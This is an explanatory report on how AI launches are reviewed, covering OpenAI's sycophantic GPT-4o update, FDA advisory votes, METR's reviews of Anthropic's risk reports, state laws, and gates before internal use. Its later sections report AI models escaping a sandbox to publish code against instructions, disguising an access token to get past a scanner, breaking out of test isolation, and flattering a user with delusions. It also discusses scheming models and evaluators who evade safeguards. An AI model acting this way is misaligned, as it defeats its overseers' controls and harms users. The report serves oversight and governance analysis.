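The user trial was particularly weak evidence because people will probably like a model at first if its fault is telling them what they want to hear. A larger trial measuring the same thing might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

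OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users then reported. ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them. These individual reports don't show how common such answers were, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

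By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could make these changes because it hosted the model, but it could not take back the advice that people had already received.

### Would an earlier test have helped?

A test for sycophancy would probably have given the testers evidence for their doubt. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that the company could have used. Anthropic had shown in 2023 that systems trained on human preferences often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Someone reviewing the plan to train on thumbs-up ratings could therefore have predicted this failure.

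The test would have needed to resemble the problem. Much of the existing research tested whether models agree with a user's factual mistakes or political opinions. A model could do well on those questions and still encourage a user to act on a delusion. A better test might consist of 200 messages in which people describe harmful plans or strange beliefs. Suppose the current model encourages the user in 20 cases and the updated model does so in 60. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials, so the testers could support their objection with evidence instead of a feeling.

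Someone has to prepare the challenge before the last week by writing those messages and deciding how large an increase is too large. But the team can run the test only at the end, because OpenAI's changes seem to have caused trouble in combination. Testing each one separately in March might have found nothing.

Even a poor sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch, especially with the user trial looking so positive. OpenAI already tested its models for other bad behaviour, such as making things up, but used the results mostly to track progress and not to block releases.

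Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said testers' impressions could be enough to do so, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

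The promise to act on impressions matters most to a late objector, because it lets OpenAI stop a launch before anyone can measure what is wrong. It will also cause some false alarms, but delaying a personality update does little harm when the old version is still running. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification of them. It was also unclear who had approved the April update.

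### How often a regulator takes late advice

Drug regulation offers better figures on how often late objections succeed, which two failures can't show. Before deciding on a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of independent experts to vote on it. By then the manufacturer has usually finished its main trials. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) covers 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent, but the agency agreed less often when a committee opposed a new drug.

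| Committee's vote | Number of votes | FDA acted in line with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| For a new drug | 147 | 97% |
| Against a new drug | 60 | 67% |
| For a new use of an approved drug | 36 | 92% |
| Against a new use of an approved drug | 21 | 86% |

The FDA therefore approved a third of the new drugs that its advisers had voted against. An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), seems to contradict this. It covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA tended to be stricter than its advisers when they disagreed.

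The length of the follow-up may explain part of the difference. *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, gives details of the earlier study. In 48 cases the FDA turned down a new product that its advisers had supported, but 29 of those products later won approval. With a longer follow-up, these would count as agreements. Some agreements would also become disagreements, because a company can come back after a refusal with better evidence and win approval. The figure of one third probably overstates how often the FDA overrode its advisers on the same evidence.

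In the worked model above, late review became more valuable than challenge in the middle once the company had a 46 per cent chance of acting on an objection. The FDA's 67 per cent is well above that, but it measures agreement rather than influence. The agency's own scientists read the same trials and would have rejected some of those drugs anyway. The FDA also doesn't sell the drug, and the manufacturer has to show that it works, so the default is to refuse approval when an adviser points to missing evidence. An AI company deciding whether to deploy its own product has neither of these advantages unless it creates them.

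An agency can overrule its advisers even when they are nearly unanimous. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* reports that 10 of 11 advisers voted against Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). The FDA approved it in June 2021, and several advisers resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said it might be the agency's worst approval decision in memory.

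The advisers had considered whether the trials showed that the drug helped patients. The FDA used a different route, accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on an indirect sign of benefit. Here the sign was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency could therefore accept much of the advisers' criticism and still approve the drug. Similarly, a release committee could hear an objection to a full launch and then approve a "limited preview" for a million people. The committee could prevent this by asking its reviewers to vote again whenever the proposal changes.

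### Leaving the reviewers out

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The aducanumab decision prompted Kesselheim and colleagues to examine this in *Unwanted Advice* (2022). *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports their finding that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. Some of the drugs that did not go to a committee may have been too straightforward to need one. Still, the 88 per cent agreement rate covers only the questions that the FDA chose to put to a vote.

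Microsoft reportedly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without clearance from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review models before release, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which relays an investigation by *The New Yorker*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned about the test informally after a meeting. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, and confirmed it only after the investigation appeared. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's chatbot months before its troubled public debut.

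However good the safety board's judgement was, it made no difference, because Microsoft could launch without the board's approval. The shuttle task force's idea of a third key would help here if the company's systems enforced it. Heron's developer could set up its systems so that nobody can switch on a new model for customers until a reviewer outside the release team has entered an approval.

### Which late objections stop a launch?

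NASA often stopped launches. On the day Thiokol's engineers failed to stop Challenger's launch, crosswinds had already delayed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how NASA halted shuttle flights, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal balls inside support rods. Engineers could see how either fault might destroy a shuttle, whereas O-ring damage had happened repeatedly without disaster, so it looked like a nuisance.

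Clear evidence of danger helps, but the advisers on aducanumab had full trial results and were still overruled. Formal power helps too, but Thiokol apparently had enough to stop the Challenger launch and dropped its objection within about half an hour. The commission concluded that Thiokol changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. An outside reviewer who hopes for more work from Heron's developer could come under similar pressure. Escalation of commitment might have made NASA's managers more stubborn, but Thiokol's business interest is enough to explain why its managers gave way.

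Written limits seem to have made the biggest practical difference at NASA. They influenced which facts staff reported to their superiors, even when staff left out more important ones. Aldrich, for example, heard about the recovery ships but not about the O-rings. If NASA had set a minimum joint temperature in 1985, Mulloy would have needed permission to launch below it, and Thiokol's engineers would only have had to show that the temperature was too low. The importance of written limits is an inference from a handful of cases, most of them failures.

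The reviewer who found that Heron had changed since its July tests has a fairly strong case by these standards. The company can check the claim in minutes, the January rule already requires new tests, and the request is specific. A tester who says in the same week that Heron has become oddly eager to agree has a much weaker case, although the danger may be greater. The tester should avoid Rockwell's mistake and say plainly, "Do not launch until we have compared the two versions." If someone wrote suitable messages in the summer, the comparison might take a day.

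The company can also make a late objection easier to accept by having a tested version ready to launch instead. When OpenAI prepared to launch the original GPT-4o in 2024, it had little time for testing. A company representative said, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that its leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which had already been tested, if the last tests found anything alarming. Heron's developer could do the same with the July version. Customers would get a slightly less capable model on 1 October, and nobody would have to cancel the advertising.

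## Can outside reviewers object in time to matter?

Under Anthropic's timetable for outside reviewers of its risk reports, Heron's reviewer might have commented four weeks after the launch instead of nine days before it.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to share the report with outside reviewers within one week of that handover, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If Heron's developer did the same and the board received the report on 22 September, the reviewers could get it as late as 29 September and publish as late as 29 October, four weeks after Heron's launch date of 1 October.

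Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust begin theirs, and that it may require this later. A review that early could also influence the chief executive, who already receives any outside feedback that arrives before the decision. But to give reviewers 30 days before 22 September, Heron's developer would have to finish its report by 23 August, while its engineers were still building the safeguards. Reviewers would have more influence over the decision, but they would be working from a less accurate description of the product.

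Anthropic's reviewers receive a private version of the report, with only the cuts that the law or the company's legal rights require. They assess its evidence and reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and judge whether the cuts in the public version are reasonable, but they cannot delay anything. Anthropic chooses them, subject to the trust's approval, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone who works there.

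### When does Anthropic have to hold a review?

Anthropic must complete an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross the threshold if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

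Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote in an early November filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This is enough under the policy, which counts expected acceleration.

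The statement did not start a review by itself, because the review duty applies to risk reports. Anthropic had published its latest risk report in August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If that report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, Anthropic will have to put it through a full outside review.

Anthropic could still try to avoid a required review by arguing that no model in the next report has crossed the threshold. The policy defines a highly capable *model*, whereas Anthropic's statement concerned its rate of progress and models still to come. This would be a strained reading, since Anthropic wrote the threshold to include expected acceleration, and it has already invited reviews that it did not have to hold. But an outsider insisting on a review would first have to win that argument.

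### METR and the pilot report

The non-profit METR has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Its first review covered the 2025 pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might commit sabotage. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team also reviewed that report.

METR received the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, the evidence on Opus 4's capability threshold, and samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

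One item on the checklist concerned the model's written reasoning, which staff read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first said that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. An outsider who read only the finished document would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

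METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with the report. The published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original problems. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything down. METR thought this was unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

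The public version omits technical details that Anthropic cut about training, data filtering and differences between its models. METR considered these cuts justified. Anthropic also had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, and asked for no changes.

The process took 69 days, from 20 August to 28 October, and Anthropic released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in that time.

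### Four more reviews

METR reviewed three more of Anthropic's reports in 2026, the last of them in two parts.

| Anthropic's report | Report published | METR's review published | Gap | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | None | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days | Opus 4.6 |
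| February risk report, section on automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Over two months | Opus 4.6 |
| August risk report, section on misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days | Opus 5.5, in September |
| August risk report, section on automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days | Opus 5.5, in September |

Anthropic often learned of METR's objections before the public did. In March, for example, METR reviewed both the original report on Opus 4.6 and a revised version Anthropic had sent on 3 March (METR, 2026). The gaps in the table therefore overstate how long Anthropic waited for advice, though they don't overstate how long its customers waited.

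The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate it.

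METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted it because of what people had learned since the launch. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Waiting made the verdict more reliable, but some of the new evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model.

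Anthropic was expected to correct the public report, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the planned changes. By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR (2026) points out that neither the report nor the review covered it.

### Did Anthropic understate how fast it was moving?

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which the company's threshold for automated research would apply.

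Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of the acceleration just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

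Anthropic's public statement could be literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the measurement is too rough to distinguish the two numbers, and a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff did. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

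METR could make this criticism because it had seen far more than the report. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes, however, that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

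METR's best estimate was that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. These figures make it plausible, but not certain, that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

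METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of what the evaluators had found most informative, so the public cannot examine it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would be dangerous. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

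Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the declaration, since its staff had been discussing the subject with the company for weeks. But Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, and its declaration cited expected progress, while METR had cited observed progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the same public figures showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

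The finding also makes slow reviews harder to defend. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the 83 days between the August report and METR's review as it used to make in five months. A review that takes the same number of days each year will be further behind the newest model each time.

### What governments test before a launch

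Some outside groups, including METR, test models before release. On 22 September, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5, listed in its *Updates*. The best-known official testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI safety institutes.

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch and published them in November. They routinely got round the built-in safeguards, and Anthropic released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, because other companies' models had the same weakness and Anthropic did not consider this one capable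 enough to need its stronger protections. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way before its full release that December. In both cases they said their time was limited but did not publish how many days they had.

Private testers have sometimes complained of very short deadlines. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. A few days may be enough to run an existing set of questions, but not to find a strange result, design a better test and run it.

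The clearest official successes have been repairs to safeguards, some of which OpenAI described in September 2025. OpenAI gave the British institute access to unreleased safeguards, versions of its models without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its software and filters in response. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the centre had used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked and found the flaws only after the release.

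Anthropic gave a similar account that month, saying that the two bodies had attacked successive versions of its filters and that one of their methods was effective enough that it redesigned part of the system. Neither company described postponing or cancelling a launch because of these tests.

Short visits seem to work well when the testers are looking for something specific that the company can fix. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, one person from METR and another from the research organisation Redwood Research also found several. Heron's developer could fit a similar exercise into August without moving the launch. It would be much harder to decide in three weeks whether the whole risk report is right.

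### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring an outside check before launch. A company that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to its own tests, as part of the risk assessment it completes before putting the model on the market. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A company can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early and could not find any. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work. A company can also decline to sign the code, but must then show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

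California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes an explanation of how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. A company could truthfully report that no outsiders took part and launch the same day. The disclosures could still help critics, because a company that used outside evaluators for its last four models would have to reveal that it used none for the fifth.

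New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they can affect the next launch but not the one that caused the incident.

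Illinois goes further with a new law that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But annual audits aren't timed to model releases. If Heron's developer had its audit each March, the auditors would arrive five months after the launch and might find two newer models in use. They could still discover that the company had broken its own rules in September, and executives who expect such an audit have a reason to keep better records.

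None of the three state laws requires outside approval before a launch. An objector who wants to stop a release therefore has to persuade the company or find a regulator willing to use some other power.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Reviewers who already know the company when a risk report arrives don't need two months to catch up. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff do.

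Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified.

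*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published five days after the announcement, was agreed under the older, weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic didn't block it or ask them to change a conclusion, but readers had to take the reviewers' word for that, and a reviewer who knows that the company holds a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

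Anthropic compares its new arrangement with METR to the way bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners work for the government and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would place evaluators inside frontier labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's review of the pilot report took 69 days, and its review of the August section on automated research appeared after 83, so both would have fitted within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

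David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some merit. A company that already has evaluators in its offices would spend little to comply with such a law, while a new competitor would have to build the whole system from scratch. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to gain from rules that slowed its rivals.

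On the other hand, the waiting period would do the most harm to whichever company had the strongest models, and lawmakers can exempt small developers, as New York did with its revenue limit. An interested party can also be right about what would make its industry safer. Whether the law favoured the big labs would depend largely on details such as who picks the evaluators. A lab could look for lenient evaluators if it chose its own, but this would be harder if a public body assigned them.

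The evaluators could also be captured in a more ordinary way. Heron's embedded challenger gradually came to defend the tests the team had adopted, and the same could happen to six people with desks at Anthropic. They have a separate employer and their own funding, which should help. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it cannot do this kind of work unless companies let it in. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process and how hard it contested redactions.

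Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but every outsider with a company laptop increases the risk of a leak. A lab can reasonably limit how many outsiders it admits, which makes it more important whom it chooses.

For most releases, the benefits of access seem worth some loss of independence. METR found the problem with the model's reasoning because it could ask follow-up questions, and it could challenge "not yet by a factor of 2" because it had seen the private estimate. A completely independent reviewer with only the public reports would have missed both. Evaluators would lose less independence if the lab set the length of their access before they started, so that a harsh review could not end it early.

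## Is public release already too late a point for challenge?

The company's own engineers start using Heron in June, three months before the committee reviews it in September. Suppose that in July, Heron is working alone on a bug when it finds an employee's password in a log file and uses it to enter a server that holds other models' weights. Even a flawless review in September would come two months too late to prevent this.

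A review tied to public release suits dangers that arise from public use, such as a customer seeking help with a pathogen. Other dangers arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Some researchers think these include the gravest ones, and want a gate, meaning a required review and approval, before staff start using a model at all.

### The case for a gate before internal use

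*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that companies will have growing reasons to keep their most advanced systems to themselves. A model that can do AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors can't rent it. A company might never release some of its models, and a review tied to release would never cover them.

An internal model can also have fewer safeguards than the public version and far more access to the developer's systems. The engineers' copy of Heron may be able to change the developer's code or start a training run, which customers can't do.

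Stix and colleagues worry most about a scheming model. If staff unknowingly used one to automate AI research, it could gain access to more and more of the company's resources while appearing to do its job. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes a related danger, in which a model used widely within an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A September review would then rely on results that the model had helped produce.

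*AI Behind Closed Doors* also warns that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself out of public view might gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before any government noticed.

In 2025 these were scenarios, but companies now rely heavily on their own models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and decided whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. This human involvement gives some protection against a model running the research unnoticed, but the protection will weaken as models need less help.

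Stix and colleagues want companies to test highly advanced systems for scheming before internal use, decide who may use them and for what, and put the decision to a dedicated oversight board. A separate team would monitor the systems afterwards. The proposal draws on rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which limit access and use inside the organisation that handles them. Under this proposal, the security engineer at Heron's developer who objected in June could have done so at a formal meeting, before colleagues had come to like the tool.

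### What an earlier gate would cost

Suppose Heron's developer needed approval before each of six stages of training and internal use, and each approval took four working days. The approvals would add almost five weeks to the schedule, during which rented chips might sit idle and rivals would keep working. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" when it tightened the security of its research systems in summer 2026.

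Kahn quotes an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. He also argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Even someone who sees serious drawbacks to delay can therefore accept some delay.

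Early reviewers also have to judge an unfinished model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. A reviewer who finds in May that Heron answers dangerous questions has learned little about the product, because the company doesn't train Heron to refuse them until August. A good result in May is also weak evidence, since months of further training could change it.

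This objection is weaker for dangerous abilities than for behaviour. If Heron can already break into a well-defended computer in May, more training probably won't make it worse at this, so a bad result is a sound reason to stop. An early gate can also settle whether the company is able to contain the model in its present state, without settling whether customers will be safe. Missing safety training makes the containment question more urgent. OpenAI didn't need a finished product to test its containment. It had its strongest models attack it, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

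A gate could also block the people trying to make the model safer. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment work, while much of the other work on its model Astra stayed paused.

### The model that kept trying

Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 show how dangers from internal use become known. The first involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to this model after seeing behaviour that its tests had missed. The company had restored limited access several weeks before this disclosure, but it did not say when the pause began.

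In one case, OpenAI had the model enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its work.

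OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Several later records built on it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did no harm and may have done some good, but it showed that even limited, monitored use inside a company can have irreversible effects outside it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

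During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long tasks, and trained this model to retain them better. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions instead of checking them one at a time, and can halt the session until the user reviews it.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. In another case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. A stricter reviewer might have rated these as more severe. The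 rerun was also an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind.

This case can support either side of the argument about early gates. A test before internal use would probably have passed the model, since OpenAI's existing tests did not cover what went wrong. Someone might have predicted the problem in a pre-mortem by asking what a model that never gives up would do when blocked, but that is easier to say in hindsight. However, OpenAI could spot the failures and pause because it had limited access to the model and was monitoring it. An early gate can ensure limited access and monitoring even when its tests are poor.

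### How the Astra delay unfolded

In July, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Astra was not involved, but the incident and Astra's own test results slowed its development.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
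|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses internal work on the model that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It announces the two-week training pause, and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
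| 28 August | It restarts the large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical, and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The finding of 7 August is good evidence that a company can learn something decisive from an unfinished model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion the night before, from a few days of tests and expert assessments. To confirm it, OpenAI had Astra attack 20 flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. The flaws were all recently disclosed, because the model might have seen older ones in training. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

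The sequence also supports protecting internal work earlier. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In that respect, customers' use of its models was better protected than its own research. Tests of a model's most dangerous capabilities have to remove some of those safeguards, so they need stronger containment instead.

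Outsiders had little time to object to the final decision. They learned two days before Astra's release that it was officially Critical, although the August warning had given them almost four weeks' notice of the possibility. The large training run had restarted four days before the designation. Outsiders also cannot tell how long the delay was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the timing of the release had been unclear to begin with.

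### A rule, an incident or a person?

The long-running model's behaviour led to the first pause. OpenAI attributes the pause to "incidents like these" and does not cite a threshold or name anyone who called for it.

The two-week training pause also followed an incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. That may be true of the safeguards, some of which OpenAI could have been planning already. But in its own account of 1 September, OpenAI says it paused training after the incident to strengthen the systems used for training.

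An incident doesn't always lead to a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, in their case because they had mistakenly been given internet access. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The slowdown that began on 7 August is the clearest case of a rule prompting action. OpenAI had set the Critical threshold in advance, so nobody had to argue from scratch that a model as good as Astra at breaking into computers was dangerous. The company's tests suggested that Astra might have reached the threshold, and Axios reports that the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to slow down.

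The rule still left OpenAI a lot of discretion. On 7 August, it stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements, whereas the framework prescribes stopping all development for a Critical model. It could justify this because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical. When it did so on 1 September, it considered the safeguards good enough. There was therefore no announced date on which all work on Astra had to stop. A critic could reply that a model should count as Critical until someone shows that it isn't.

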